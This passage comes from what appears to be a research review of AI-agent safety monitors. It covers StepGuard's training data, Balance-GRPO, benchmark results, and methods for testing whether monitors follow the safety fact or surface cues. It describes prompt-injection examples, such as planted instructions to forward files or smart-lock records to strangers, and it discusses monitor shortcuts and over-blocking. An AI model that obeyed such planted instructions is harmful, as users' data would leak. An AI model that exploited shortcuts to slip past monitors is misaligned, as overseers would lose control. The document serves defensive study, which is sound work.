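StepGen, the data engine behind StepGuard, builds the danger into a plan from the start, whereas AuraGen adds it to a finished harmless plan. StepGen first samples a source of risk (such as an instruction hidden in a tool's result), a way for the agent to fail, a type of harm, and 8 to 15 tools. The language model GLM-5.1 then drafts a task in which the risk would arise naturally and turns the draft into a plan meant to have exactly one unsafe step. StepGen discards plans with none or more than one.

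GLM-5.1 next plays both the agent and the tools, and runs the plan through the unsafe step. StepGen keeps everything before that step and regenerates the rest twice, once with an agent that refuses and once with an agent that finishes the task safely. It also creates a separate harmless trace that uses the same set of tools. For the sales file, a group might look like this:

| Trace | History | What the agent does next | Label |
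|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | The agent finds the file and reads a message with a planted instruction to copy in a stranger | Sends the file to the partner and the stranger | Unsafe |
| Refusal | The same | Explains that the instruction is suspicious and stops | Safe |
| Safe alternative | The same | Explains the risk and sends the file to the partner only | Safe |
| Harmless tool use | A different request, with no planted instruction | Sends a file to two people the user named | Safe |

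The last trace keeps the choice of tools from predicting danger. For 15 sensitive tools, including payment services and a command line, StepGen also pairs each unsafe call with a user-authorized call to the same tool.

GLM-5.1 labels every step and explains each label. A program then checks the format, and GLM-5.1 scores the group on six criteria, including whether the planned unsafe step is the unsafe one. In a batch of 5,250 groups, 5,048 passed the program's checks, and 1,630 (31% of the batch) also passed GLM-5.1's scoring. The filter is strict, but the same model wrote, labeled and graded the traces, so it could miss its own mistakes. Zheng and colleagues report no human check of the training labels.

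Labeling each step can correct an error that whole-trace labels hide. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor with 847 fixed rules on coding agents. The monitor flagged 86% of the dangerous traces, but more than three quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. Only 23% of the traces it flagged had an alert within three steps after the violation began, about what random timing would achieve. Step labels let training penalize the early alerts, which a whole-trace score counts as successes.

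### Supervised training and Balance-GRPO

StepGen's finished pool had 7,907 safe and 2,908 dangerous traces. Zheng and colleagues drew 3,000 examples from it for supervised training and 4,000 for reinforcement learning, with equal numbers of safe and dangerous examples overall. Each example is either a complete trace or a history followed by a proposed action. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers for supervised training, each with a short analysis, a verdict and a source of risk, and Zheng and colleagues discarded any that contradicted StepGen's labels.

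Supervised training produced a monitor that over-blocked. It was right on 91.1% of unsafe examples but only 69.3% of safe ones. To correct this, Zheng and colleagues modified GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the monitor answers each example several times, here eight, and training favors the answers that scored better than the others. An answer earned half a point for the right verdict and another half if it also named the right source of risk. Each answer's influence on training depends on its advantage:

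advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Balance-GRPO multiplies this advantage by two weights. One compensates for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe examples in a batch. The other favors the class with lower accuracy. If the target is equal accuracy, it is roughly:

weight of the less accurate class = 1 + 2 × accuracy gap

The other class keeps a weight of 1. After supervised training the gap was 21.8 points, or 0.218, so safe examples would start with a weight of about 1.4. The weight falls as the gap closes. Zheng and colleagues compared this weighting with ordinary GRPO and two simpler ways to favor safe examples. The table shows accuracy in percent.

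| Training | Safe examples | Unsafe examples | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.3 | 91.1 | 79.7 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 75.3 | 88.3 | 81.5 |
| GRPO with more safe examples | 84.5 | 76.2 | 81.4 |
| GRPO with fixed weights | 85.4 | 77.5 | 81.8 |
| Balance-GRPO | 78.4 | 86.4 | 82.2 |

Most of the overall gain came from ordinary GRPO. Balance-GRPO added 0.7 points, mainly reducing false alarms while slightly increasing missed dangers. The two simpler methods overcorrected and missed far more dangers. A developer who considers a missed danger much worse than a false alarm might prefer ordinary GRPO.

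### Accuracy on recorded traces

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the finished monitor, Qwen3-4B-Instruct (the model it was trained from), and GPT-5.4. The first three benchmarks contain complete traces. In the two parts of TS-Bench, each model judges a single proposed tool call, in tasks with planted instructions (Dojo) or openly harmful requests (Harm).

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, untrained | StepGuard | GPT-5.4 |
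|---|---|---|---|
| *ATBench* | 57.0 | 71.2 | 65.9 |
| R-Judge | 70.0 | 89.2 | 91.8 |
| ASSE Security | 84.6 | 88.6 | 91.3 |
| TS-Bench-Dojo | 86.6 | 95.7 | 93.9 |
| TS-Bench-Harm | 72.1 | 73.8 | 68.8 |

Despite its small size, StepGuard matched GPT-5.4's average of 83.0% on complete traces. Its largest lead over GPT-5.4 was on ATBench, whose risk categories StepGen also uses. On TS-Bench-Harm, it barely improved on the untrained model and did worse than Llama Guard 3, a harmful-content filter, which scored 82.2%. StepGen's pool contains few openly harmful requests, and 62.9% of its traces involve instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Adding 1,000 examples of harmful requests to the reinforcement learning data raised StepGuard's accuracy on TS-Bench-Harm by 8.3 points, so the gap was largely due to having too few such examples in training.

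Zheng and colleagues also tested two parts of StepGen's data, keeping the number of supervised examples the same. Adding step labels raised average accuracy on complete traces from 80.4% to 83.8%. Adding the harmless traces with the same tools raised F1 on TS-Bench-Harm from 69.2 to 75.2.

These gains may partly reflect variation between training runs. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues removed the 186 training examples whose tools most resembled those in the benchmarks. Accuracy rose on three benchmarks and fell on a fourth, by 2.4 to 3.2 points each. The 3.4-point gain from step labels is barely larger than those changes.

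The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. In the tool experiment, the monitor trained on all 3,000 supervised examples scored 64.1% on ATBench and 87.4% on R-Judge. To average the 83.8% reported for complete traces, it would have had to score 99.9% on ASSE Security. The two experiments must have used different versions of the monitor.

### Risks missing from the training data

To test generalization, Zheng and colleagues trained a version on only two of the eight sources of risk: malicious user requests and instructions hidden in what the agent reads. On *ATBench* traces with the other six sources, it was right 74.9% of the time. The untrained model scored 49.6%, and a version trained on all eight sources scored 76.8%. Both trained versions had only supervised training, with the same number of examples.

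The reported F1 scores make it possible to work out where the gain came from. As a share of all traces, the dangerous ones that a monitor correctly flags are:

correct flags = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1))

Here F1 and accuracy are fractions. The remaining correct verdicts are safe traces that the monitor cleared.

| Per 100 traces | Dangerous, flagged | Safe, cleared | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
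| Untrained | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| Trained on two sources | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Trained on all eight | 49 | 28 | 77 |

Training on two sources produced 31 more correct flags per 100 traces and about 6 more false alarms, so the monitor didn't simply flag everything. But some of the gain may come from the monitor learning the benchmark's definition of unsafe, which is broader than the untrained model's.

Different sources of risk can also involve the same kind of safety fact. With both a hidden instruction and a corrupted tool result, for example, the verdict can depend on whether the agent trusted something it shouldn't have. If a monitor trained on one of these does well on the other, that doesn't show it would detect an expired approval.

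A small test on outside data is more reassuring about StepGen's style. Zheng and colleagues took 100 traces from an NVIDIA dataset, read each one and labeled it by what the agent did. StepGuard was right on 67 after supervised training, 75 after ordinary GRPO and 82 after Balance-GRPO. *AgentDoG*'s 4-billion-parameter monitor was right on 57. With only 100 traces, it is uncertain which of the last two StepGuard versions is better, but their lead over *AgentDoG* is large.

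### StepGuard in running agents

Zheng and colleagues then had StepGuard check every tool call of a running agent. When it blocked a call, the agent received a message asking it to reconsider and could try something else. AgentDojo and AgentDyn measure how often planted instructions succeed, while AgentHarm gives the agent openly malicious tasks. All three benchmarks also measure how well the agent does on harmless tasks. The table shows scores in percent, and lower is better in the "Attacks" and "Harm" columns.

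| Monitor | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDojo: tasks | AgentDyn: attacks | AgentDyn: tasks | AgentHarm: harm | AgentHarm: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 89.7 | 21.2 | 73.3 | 22.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 12.3 | 93.0 | 15.7 | 70.0 | 14.0 | 67.3 |
| StepGuard, ordinary GRPO | 0.9 | 85.3 | 9.0 | 60.0 | – | – |
| StepGuard, Balance-GRPO | 1.2 | 90.7 | 9.3 | 66.7 | 3.4 | 52.8 |

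On AgentDojo, StepGuard stopped nearly all the attacks without reducing the number of tasks completed. Reweighting mattered more here than on recorded traces. It raised task completion by 5.4 points on AgentDojo and 6.7 on AgentDyn, while the share of attacks that got through rose by only 0.3 points on each. False alarms add up over a run, which may explain the difference. With StepGuard, agents made about four tool calls per AgentDojo task, so a monitor that wrongly blocked 3% of calls would interrupt about 12% of tasks.

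The result on AgentHarm is weaker. StepGuard reduced the harm score from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks fell by about a quarter, from 70.9% to 52.8%. The other monitors showed a similar trade-off. ShieldAgent, for example, reduced the harm score to 1.3 but also cut task completion to 18.7%.

StepGuard's errors on recorded traces suggest why it over-blocks. Of its 307 false alarms, 134 involved harmless uses of sensitive tools, and 79 involved agents that had met something suspicious and handled it safely. StepGen's safe traces are meant to teach these two situations, which together make up 69% of the false alarms. It is unclear whether the traces reduced such errors, because there is no comparison with a monitor trained on other data.

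### Warnings that mark the safe traces

StepGen may introduce a surface cue of its own. It instructs the agent in both safe continuations to recognize the risk and briefly explain it. When GLM-5.1 writes the agent's thoughts for the dangerous trace, it receives no information about the risk. A warning from the agent therefore tends to mark the safe traces:

| Trace | Contains something suspicious | Agent warns about it | Label |
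|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Yes | No | Unsafe |
| Refusal | Yes | Yes | Safe |
| Safe alternative | Yes | Yes | Safe |
| Harmless tool use | No | No | Safe |

A monitor could label all four correctly without examining the action, by flagging any trace in which the agent encounters something suspicious and doesn't mention it. In use, that monitor would block an agent that silently ignores a planted instruction and allow one that mentions the danger but goes ahead anyway.

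StepGuard can receive such warnings because its input may include the agent's recorded thoughts, according to its model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Such warnings also occur in the test data. In one *ATBench* trace that StepGuard correctly judged safe, the user asks the agent to publish a false fraud allegation about Tesla. The agent writes in its thoughts that it will use verified data "rather than the unsupported override".

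Some of the false alarms are consistent with this shortcut. In one, a user asks for recent tweets on a topic, and one of the tweets contains an instruction to e-mail someone's smart-lock records to a stranger. The agent quotes the tweet and does nothing else, but StepGuard labels the trace unsafe. An overly cautious monitor could make the same mistake, so the example doesn't prove that StepGuard relies on the shortcut.

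The results from running agents don't settle the question either. If the harmless tasks in AgentDojo contained no planted instructions, a monitor with this shortcut would stop attacks without interrupting those tasks, much as StepGuard did. The 100 traces from NVIDIA include 25 in which an agent met an attack and did nothing unsafe. These could help settle it, but Zheng and colleagues don't report their accuracy separately, giving only a combined figure of 76% for these and 25 ordinary safe traces.

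StepGuard's weights are public, so anyone could run it on test traces with the agent's reasoning and warnings deleted and count how many verdicts change. A developer building new pairs could remove the agent's reasoning from every trace, or add safe continuations without a warning and dangerous ones with a warning. Refusals would still be easy to recognize because they contain no tool call.

### Whether pairing caused the gains

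Zheng and colleagues didn't test the effect of removing the pairing. In their two data experiments, they removed step labels and harmless tool use. In the appendix experiments, they changed the class weights, added harmful requests, and filtered out familiar tools. StepGuard's results show that StepGen's data is useful, but the same number of unpaired traces with step labels might have worked just as well.

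Some pairs may also have been lost before training. Zheng and colleagues describe drawing individual examples from the pool and don't mention keeping groups together. If they drew the safe ones at random, roughly a third of the dangerous traces would have lost both safe continuations. The training data is public, and traces from the same group begin with the same text, so a program could count the remaining pairs.

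StepGen's pairs keep the history the same and change the action, while Chen and colleagues' policy-record pair keeps the action the same and changes a fact in the history. A monitor can't predict the label from a shared history, but it often can from the action alone, as with AuraGen's inserted risks. The pairs of authorized and unsafe calls to the same tool address this problem, but only for 15 tools.

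In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct comparison, though for chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. They found the chatbot's first harmful reply in each unsafe conversation and made two training examples from that conversation. The safe example stops at the chatbot's previous reply, and the unsafe one continues through the harmful reply. They then trained one guard on these examples and another on the same number of complete conversations.

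The pairs lowered the false-positive rate from 45.90% to 27.05% and raised accuracy by 3.26 points. The reported rates and the size of the test set imply these counts:

| Training data | False alarms (of 329 safe examples) | Missed harms (of 528 unsafe examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete conversations | 151 | 104 |
| Pairs with a shared history | 89 | 138 |

The guard trained on pairs made 62 fewer false alarms but missed 34 more harmful replies, so part of the change is a shift toward leniency. Liao and colleagues also cut the test conversations in the same way as the pairs, which favors the guard trained on pairs. The two training sets differ in where their conversations end as well as in whether they are paired. The result suggests that pairs with a shared history can reduce over-blocking, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pairing.

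### The missing experiment

A proper test would train the same model on paired and unpaired traces of equal number and similar content, then test it on a kind of safety fact that neither set contained. Helbling and colleagues did not clearly hold the number of images equal in their test of paired images, and no agent study here has made the comparison. It could use three training sets:

| Training set | Histories | Traces | How the traces are chosen |
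|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | 1,500 | 3,000 | Both the safe and the dangerous version of each history |
| Randomized | 3,000 | 3,000 | One version of each history, chosen by coin toss |
| Ordinary | 3,000 | 3,000 | Safe and dangerous traces from separately planned tasks |

The same model should write all the traces, with the same tools, similar lengths and equal numbers of safe and dangerous examples. The two traces in each pair should have the same proposed action but differ in one safety fact in the history, because the test is whether pairs teach a monitor to use that fact. None of the three sets should include the agent's warnings.

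The randomized set is needed because random assignment can also separate the label from its context. If a coin toss decides whether each history gets its safe or dangerous version, no unedited feature of the history can predict the label except by chance. With 3,000 traces, a chance correlation would typically be about 1/√3,000, or 0.02. Pairing reduces the correlation to exactly zero but covers half as many histories. Lack of variety is one likely reason edited examples did no better than new ones in natural language inference.

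Comparing the randomized set with the ordinary one would show whether breaking the link between context and label helps. Comparing the paired set with the randomized one would show whether a monitor benefits from seeing both versions of the same history. StepGuard's results do not rule out any of the three sets doing best.

For the test, the developer could train on three of the four kinds of fact (authorization, constraint, effect, and scope or consent) and hold out the fourth, then repeat for each kind. Chen and colleagues' 300 pairs are a natural test set. The developer should also test the model before training. Most models already follow constraints well, so holding out constraints would mainly show whether training on the other three kinds weakens that ability, as one would expect from the argument about unedited features.

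With 75 pairs of each kind, however, the margin of error for a single score is up to 11 percentage points. About 400 pairs of each kind, from many more templates, would reduce it to 5 points. The monitors should also judge ordinary traces, to show whether better scores on pairs come with more false alarms. Felicia and colleagues' test set would suit this because only 8.1% of its 7,935 traces are dangerous.

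The experiment would need little computing. Three training sets, four held-out kinds and five repeated runs make 60 training runs. If each took about 2 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip, as StepGuard's supervised stage did, the whole experiment would take about 120 hours. Building the data would be harder. If 31% of attempts passed the filter, as in StepGen's batch, 3,000 usable histories would require about 9,700 attempts, and people would still have to check a sample of the labels.

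## Testing whether a monitor follows the safety fact

A monitor can score well on an ordinary test set by relying on a shortcut, so its accuracy there doesn't show whether it uses the safety fact. A better test changes the fact and checks that the verdict changes, then changes something irrelevant and checks that the verdict stays the same. Researchers first developed both checks for language tasks.

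### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, edited test examples from ten existing datasets. Most of the editors had helped create the dataset they worked on. They first listed the abilities each dataset was supposed to test, then made small edits that targeted those abilities and usually changed the correct answer. In a dataset about pairs of photos, for example, they changed the number of dogs in a sentence from two to three.

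Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 of them took 17 to 50 hours. The editors did not look at a model's answers as they worked, because looking would have tailored the test to one model's mistakes.

They then tested a model that was strong at the time on each dataset. The table shows five of the ten results, in percent. Consistency is the share of sets in which the model got every member right, including the original.

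| Dataset | Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | Does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Questions that require counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photos? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |

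Across all ten datasets, the models scored 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the edited examples than on the originals, and their consistency ranged from 8.0% to 78.8%. Difficulty alone does not explain the drop, because on the four datasets also tested on people, human scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores fell by 4.6 to 15.2.

The clearest failure was in grammatical parsing. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". If the sentence ends in "with great urgency" instead, that phrase belongs to "demanded". The parser scored 95.7% on a standard test but got both versions right in only 17.3% of such pairs. Since there were only two plausible answers, it must usually have given the same one to both versions, based on the words before the phrase. A monitor that judges uploads by the tool's name would fail in the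 same way.

### Scoring both verdicts together

A monitor is consistent on a minimal pair if it allows the safe trace and blocks the dangerous one. A monitor that blocks everything is right on half of the traces but consistent on none of the pairs. For a better monitor, the number of consistent pairs depends on how its errors are spread across the pairs. The table shows possible results for 100 pairs.

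| Monitor | Both verdicts right | Same verdict for both versions | Both verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for each trace | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 85% accurate on each side, errors never in the same pair | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 85% accurate on each side, errors independent | 72 | 26 | 2 |
| 85% accurate on each side, errors always in the same pair | 85 | 0 | 15 |

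A monitor with 85% accuracy on each side can therefore get anywhere from 70% to 85% of the pairs right. In general:

consistency = accuracy on safe versions + accuracy on dangerous versions − 1 + share of pairs with both verdicts wrong

The first three terms equal the rise in the share of "block" verdicts from the safe versions to the dangerous ones, which Chen and colleagues used as the score for their 300 pairs. That score is therefore the lowest consistency a model could have.

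On IMDb, the formula gives a minimum consistency of 78.0%. BERT's was 77.8%, which matches apart from rounding or small differences in the test data. This means BERT almost never got both reviews in a pair wrong. When it failed, it usually missed the edit and gave both reviews the same label.

Other common scores can hide this kind of failure. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark of recorded traces that ranks monitors by F1. If a share *p* of the traces is dangerous, a monitor that blocks everything has an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*). On R-Judge, where *p* is 52.7%, its F1 is 0.690. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower, even though all five could tell safe traces from dangerous ones to some extent.

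Consistency can also separate models with similar accuracy. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) introduces 163 pairs of sentences in a mixture of Hindi and English. Many contrast a slur used against a woman with a sentence that condemns the same slur. Two simple classifiers had accuracies of 82.5% and 84.7%, but consistencies of 58.9% and 71.2%. A frontier language model got everything right, so this test is too easy to compare strong models.

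Harder contrast sets were still difficult for the models of early 2025. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, tested OpenAI's o3-mini on CondaQA, a set of questions about negation. It answered 72.4% of the original questions correctly, but it answered every question correctly in only 45.9% of the contrast sets. People scored 91.9% and 81.6% on the same two measures.

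Gill and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo write new edits for two datasets. Researchers generally preferred these edits to human ones because GPT-4 Turbo followed the guidelines more closely. But the models being tested did better on GPT-4 Turbo's edits than on human ones, and their ranking differed between the two. Developers who use a language model to write test pairs should therefore include some that people wrote.

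### Pairs that fail because of the threshold

Many monitors produce a probability of danger, and a threshold turns it into a verdict. Such a monitor can respond to the safety fact and still give both traces in a pair the same verdict. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) shows this with models that read images and text. In one pair, a user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains, once from above a rail yard and once from the track. Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, gave a probability of danger of 8.5% for the rail yard and 26.9% for the track. It correctly ranked the track as more dangerous, but with a threshold of 50% it classified both scenes as safe.

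A test should therefore also report how often the dangerous version receives the higher score. Random guessing would score 50% on this measure and 25% on getting both verdicts right. If a monitor ranks most pairs correctly but gets both verdicts right for only a few, its developer should try a different threshold before collecting more training pairs.

A new threshold won't always be enough. Suppose a monitor scores uploads between 5% and 10% and deletions between 60% and 70%. It could rank every pair correctly, but no single threshold would work for both kinds of action. Barrios and Barrios found a milder form of this problem. For the two models that ranked best on one benchmark, a better threshold would have closed only 32% to 45% of the gap between ranking and labeling accuracy. Most of the remaining gap arose because some safe scenes scored higher than dangerous scenes from other pairs.

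### Sensitivity and invariance

A monitor can pass every pair without using the safety fact. If all the original traces are safe and all the edited ones are dangerous, a monitor that blocks any trace with signs of editing would get every pair right. To catch such a monitor, the test also needs edits that don't change whether a trace is safe or dangerous.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define two scores for this purpose. Sensitivity is the share of label-flipping edits after which the verdict changes, and invariance is the share of label-preserving edits after which it stays the same. If all the originals are safe, four simple monitors would score as follows, in percent:

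| Monitor | Sensitivity | Invariance | Both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Blocks anything that looks edited | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Always gives the wrong verdict | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Uses the safety fact | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Neither score limits the other, because each measures verdicts on a different set of edits. Chen, Chen and colleagues prove this by constructing a judge for any combination of scores. The judge keeps its verdict with one chosen probability after a label-preserving edit and changes it with another after a label-flipping edit. A developer who has confirmed that a monitor ignores tags, tool names and formatting therefore still doesn't know whether it notices a withdrawn permission.

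The table also shows that these two scores are not enough, because sensitivity counts any change of verdict, even one in the wrong direction. A test should therefore measure consistency as well.

Label-preserving edits are most useful when they resemble the label-flipping ones. For the upload to the partner company, a developer could make these changes to the safe trace:

| Edit | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict would suggest |
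|---|---|---|
| The policy record now prohibits transfers to the partner | Changes to block | The monitor misses the safety fact |
| The record permits the transfer in different words | Stays at allow | The monitor relies on particular wording |
| The record also prohibits transfers to another company | Stays at allow | The monitor reacts to any prohibition |
| The upload tool has a new name | Stays at allow | The monitor relies on the tool's name |

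The second and third edits change the same record as the first. If the same editor writes all three, a monitor can't pass by detecting that editor's style.

### Seven judges of scientific claims

Chen, Chen and colleagues measured both scores for seven language models that judged whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. This task resembled an agent monitor's, since the verdict could depend on a few words. Label-flipping edits made a claim broader, such as by extending it from one basin to all basins, or stronger, such as by removing the word "may". Label-preserving edits changed the format, style or word order.

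Three people labeled each pair without knowing which sentence had been edited. The researchers kept an edit only if a majority confirmed its intended effect. They also had each model grade the claims on a scale, then chose cutoffs that kept every model's invariance at 0.90 or above. Otherwise, a model could have seemed more sensitive just because its cutoff made its verdicts less stable.

On average, the seven models kept their verdict after 94.5% of the label-preserving edits but changed it after 31.9% of the label-flipping ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict most often after label-flipping edits (56.1%), and Llama 4 Scout least often (9.3%). All seven changed their verdicts more often when the edit made a claim broader than when it made a claim stronger, with averages of 38.3% and 26.2%.

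The low average may exaggerate the problem. A model may notice a change but give both versions the same grade because the scale is too coarse. Whether a claim is too strong is also a matter of degree, while a record often clearly permits or forbids an action. Models changed their verdicts much more often when Chen and colleagues changed one fact in an agent trace. The result for scientific claims is evidence that a model with stable verdicts can still have low sensitivity, but it shouldn't be used to estimate the sensitivity of agent monitors.

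The study also shows how easily an edit meant to be harmless can change the correct answer. The researchers asked a language model to lengthen claims without changing their meaning, but it added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. For 67.4% of the first 46 edits, a majority of annotators said the edit had changed how much the sentence claimed. Telling the model to avoid such phrases didn't help, but a program that rejected them reduced the figure to 10.9%. Annotators still disagreed about whether a more precise description changes a claim, so the researchers dropped both kinds of lengthening edit. In a policy record, a similar edit could accidentally add an approval with a phrase such as "as agreed with the legal team".

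### An audit in three levels

Demirkiran and Ernstberger applied tests of this kind to existing agent-safety data. Their audit asks three questions about a suspected surface cue:

1. Does the cue predict the labels?
2. Do a monitor's verdicts go with the cue?
3. Does the monitor's verdict change when only the cue changes?

Most of their work on single steps used data derived from AgentDojo, with 1,220 proposed actions from four domains. To answer the first question, they used rules too simple to judge safety. One of these, described earlier, memorized each tool's most common label. Its F1 fell from 0.901 to 0.495 on unseen domains, partly because only 17.3% of the steps used a tool that also occurred in another domain. For all other steps, the rule defaulted to "safe" and missed every dangerous action. Even with familiar tools, it did barely better than chance once safe and dangerous steps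 counted equally.

Benchmarks with images can have the same weakness. Barrios and Barrios found that the dangerous images in one benchmark tended to be larger. A rule that used only image size was right 82.3% of the time, which matched or beat six of seven commercial models. On a corrected set of 88 pairs, the rule's accuracy fell to chance. But neither this result nor the one for tool names shows that any model relied on these cues.

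Answering the second question requires a monitor's verdicts. In the AgentDojo data, an "INFORMATION" tag surrounds text planted by an attacker. All the dangerous steps have this tag in their history, but so do 321 of the 868 safe ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a monitor, blocked 74.5% of the safe steps with the tag and 0.4% of those without it. GPT-5.6 Luna blocked 11.2% and 0.7%, respectively.

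These differences don't prove that the tag caused the verdicts. A safe step with the tag follows an attempted attack, so a cautious monitor might block it because of that history instead of the tag. Separating these explanations requires editing the tag itself.

### Editing the tag and the tool name

For the third question, Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose 64 steps with the tag, half of them safe and half dangerous, spread evenly over the four domains. They fixed this selection before running any monitor on the edited versions, so they could not pick the steps that gave the most striking results. Each step had five versions:

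- the original
- one in which the tag read "UNTRUSTED EXTERNAL CONTENT"
- one in which a meaningless code replaced the tool's name wherever it appeared
- one with both changes
- a placebo that changed only the spacing and line breaks of the input

The placebo shows how much the verdicts vary when the content stays the same. The researchers also ran each version three times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. When Luna judged the same version of a step twice, its verdicts differed about 6% to 7% of the time. With only one run, this variation could easily have looked like an effect of the edit. The researchers mixed the order of the versions so that a gradual change in the service would not affect one version more than another. The runs took 960 calls per model.

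The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of all 64 steps that each model blocked. Luna's placebo figure follows from the paper's other results.

| Edit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| New wording in the tag | −8.33 | 0.00 |
| Tool name disguised | +11.46 | +1.04 |
| Placebo | −1.56 | +1.04 |

After subtracting the placebo effect, the two edits changed Haiku's block rate by −6.77 and +13.02 points. With both edits together, Haiku blocked 2.60 points less often than with the originals, so the two effects largely canceled out.

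Haiku blocked every dangerous step in every version, so its accuracy changed only with the share of safe steps it blocked. Its accuracy was 73.4% on the original steps, which implies that it blocked 53% of the safe ones. Accuracy rose to 81.8% with the new tag (implying 36% blocked) and fell to 62.0% with the disguised tool name (implying 76%). A benchmark's choice of tag or tool names can therefore noticeably change a monitor's score.

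The sizes of the effects are uncertain. The 95% range for the tag edit runs from −15.05 to −2.49 points, and the whole effect comes from six of the 64 steps. The steps were not a random sample, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose Haiku because its verdicts were the most strongly associated with the tag among seven models, so the result shows that such sensitivity exists but doesn't show how common it is.

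It also doesn't prove that Haiku used a shortcut. The new tag makes it clearer that the text is untrusted, which is relevant to the verdict. Disguising a tool's name removes a hint about what the tool does, although its description remained, and a monitor might reasonably be more cautious about an unfamiliar tool. Nobody did a blind check that the correct verdict was the same for both versions.

Luna's results show why the third question is necessary. Luna blocked tagged safe steps 10.5 points more often than untagged ones, but rewriting the tag had no effect on its verdicts on average. Something else in those steps may explain the difference, or Luna may respond to the tag whichever way it is worded. TS-Guard, a monitor trained for this kind of task, changed its verdict on only three of the 64 steps after the same edit.

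### Finding cues to test

These tests need a list of suspected cues, and people may overlook some. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose the cues. For natural language inference, the model examined 5,000 training examples without their labels and described patterns that seemed to recur. It wrote each pattern as a short rule that a program could evaluate as true or false, such as whether the hypothesis contains a negation.

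The rest of the process separates cues that predict the label from cues that a classifier uses:

1. A program applies each rule to the examples and keeps those that predict a label. It then repeats the test on examples it has set aside, which removes many chance patterns.
2. The researchers check whether the classifier chooses the associated label too often on examples where the cue is present but that label is wrong.
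3. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the cue but keep the correct label. The rule confirms that the cue is gone, and another language model checks the meaning.
4. The cue counts as used if removing it clearly lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label.

The process found ten cues in MultiNLI, of which BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six. One cue combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The odds of its associated label were about ten times as high when the cue was present, but neither model depended on it. A strong pattern in the data is therefore a reason to test whether a monitor depends on it, but does not show that the monitor does.

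In film reviews, the process found words that strongly predicted the sentiment, but removing them had almost no effect on BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment itself. An edit that keeps a review negative has to replace one negative phrase with another.

Ravuru and Srivastava did not test agent monitors, but a developer could adapt their method to monitors by using rules about tags, tools, the number of steps or the agent's own comments. One rule could check whether the agent warned about a planted instruction, because StepGuard might use such warnings as a shortcut.

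The method can find only cues that fit a simple rule, so it would miss a vague difference in writing style. Its edits can also change more than the cue. In a check of 100 edits, the original label was still correct after 94 of them. In the other six, the monitor might have been right to change its prediction.

### A checklist for paired tests

A developer can combine these methods in the following order:

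1. Confirm that the monitor receives the safety fact. In *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026), 272 pairs had identical visible records but opposite correct answers. Every method that used only those records made the same decisions for both versions.
2. Have people label each version separately, including the label-preserving edits.
3. Keep related traces together when dividing the data, and hold out entire templates, tools and domains for testing.
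4. Score a rule that blocks everything, and others that use only the tool name, the length of the trace or the edited record.
5. Run every test on the model before training as well as after it.
6. Report consistency and ranking separately for each kind of safety fact. Gardner and colleagues recommend labeling edits by type in advance, which makes it easier to find weaknesses.
7. Measure invariance with edits to the same records, and include a placebo and repeated runs if the monitor's answers vary.
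8. Test the monitor on unedited traces from a new source, and report false alarms and missed dangers separately.

Anyone reporting results from the last test should also say whether they weighted steps or runs equally. In one dataset that Demirkiran and Ernstberger examined, harmful runs contributed about seven steps each and harmless runs fewer than two. TS-Guard's F1 was 0.902 when every step counted equally, but 0.719 when every run counted equally.

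The results support different conclusions:

| Result | What a developer can conclude |
|---|---|
| A simple rule predicts the labels | The data contains a cue, but the monitor may not use it |
| The monitor blocks safe traces more often when the cue is present | The cue is worth testing with edits, since other differences could be responsible |
| Editing the cue changes verdicts more than the placebo does | The monitor is sensitive to that edit, which is evidence of a shortcut only if the correct verdict stayed the same |
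| Editing the cue has no clear effect | There is no sign of dependence on that detail, but the monitor may use another cue or the test may be too small |
| The monitor ranks pairs correctly but labels many of them incorrectly | It responds to the difference between the versions, and a new threshold may help |
| It ranks pairs no better than chance | It doesn't use the fact in these traces, perhaps because it can't find or interpret it |
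| It passes the pairs but changes its verdict after label-preserving edits | It may be reacting to wording or signs of editing |
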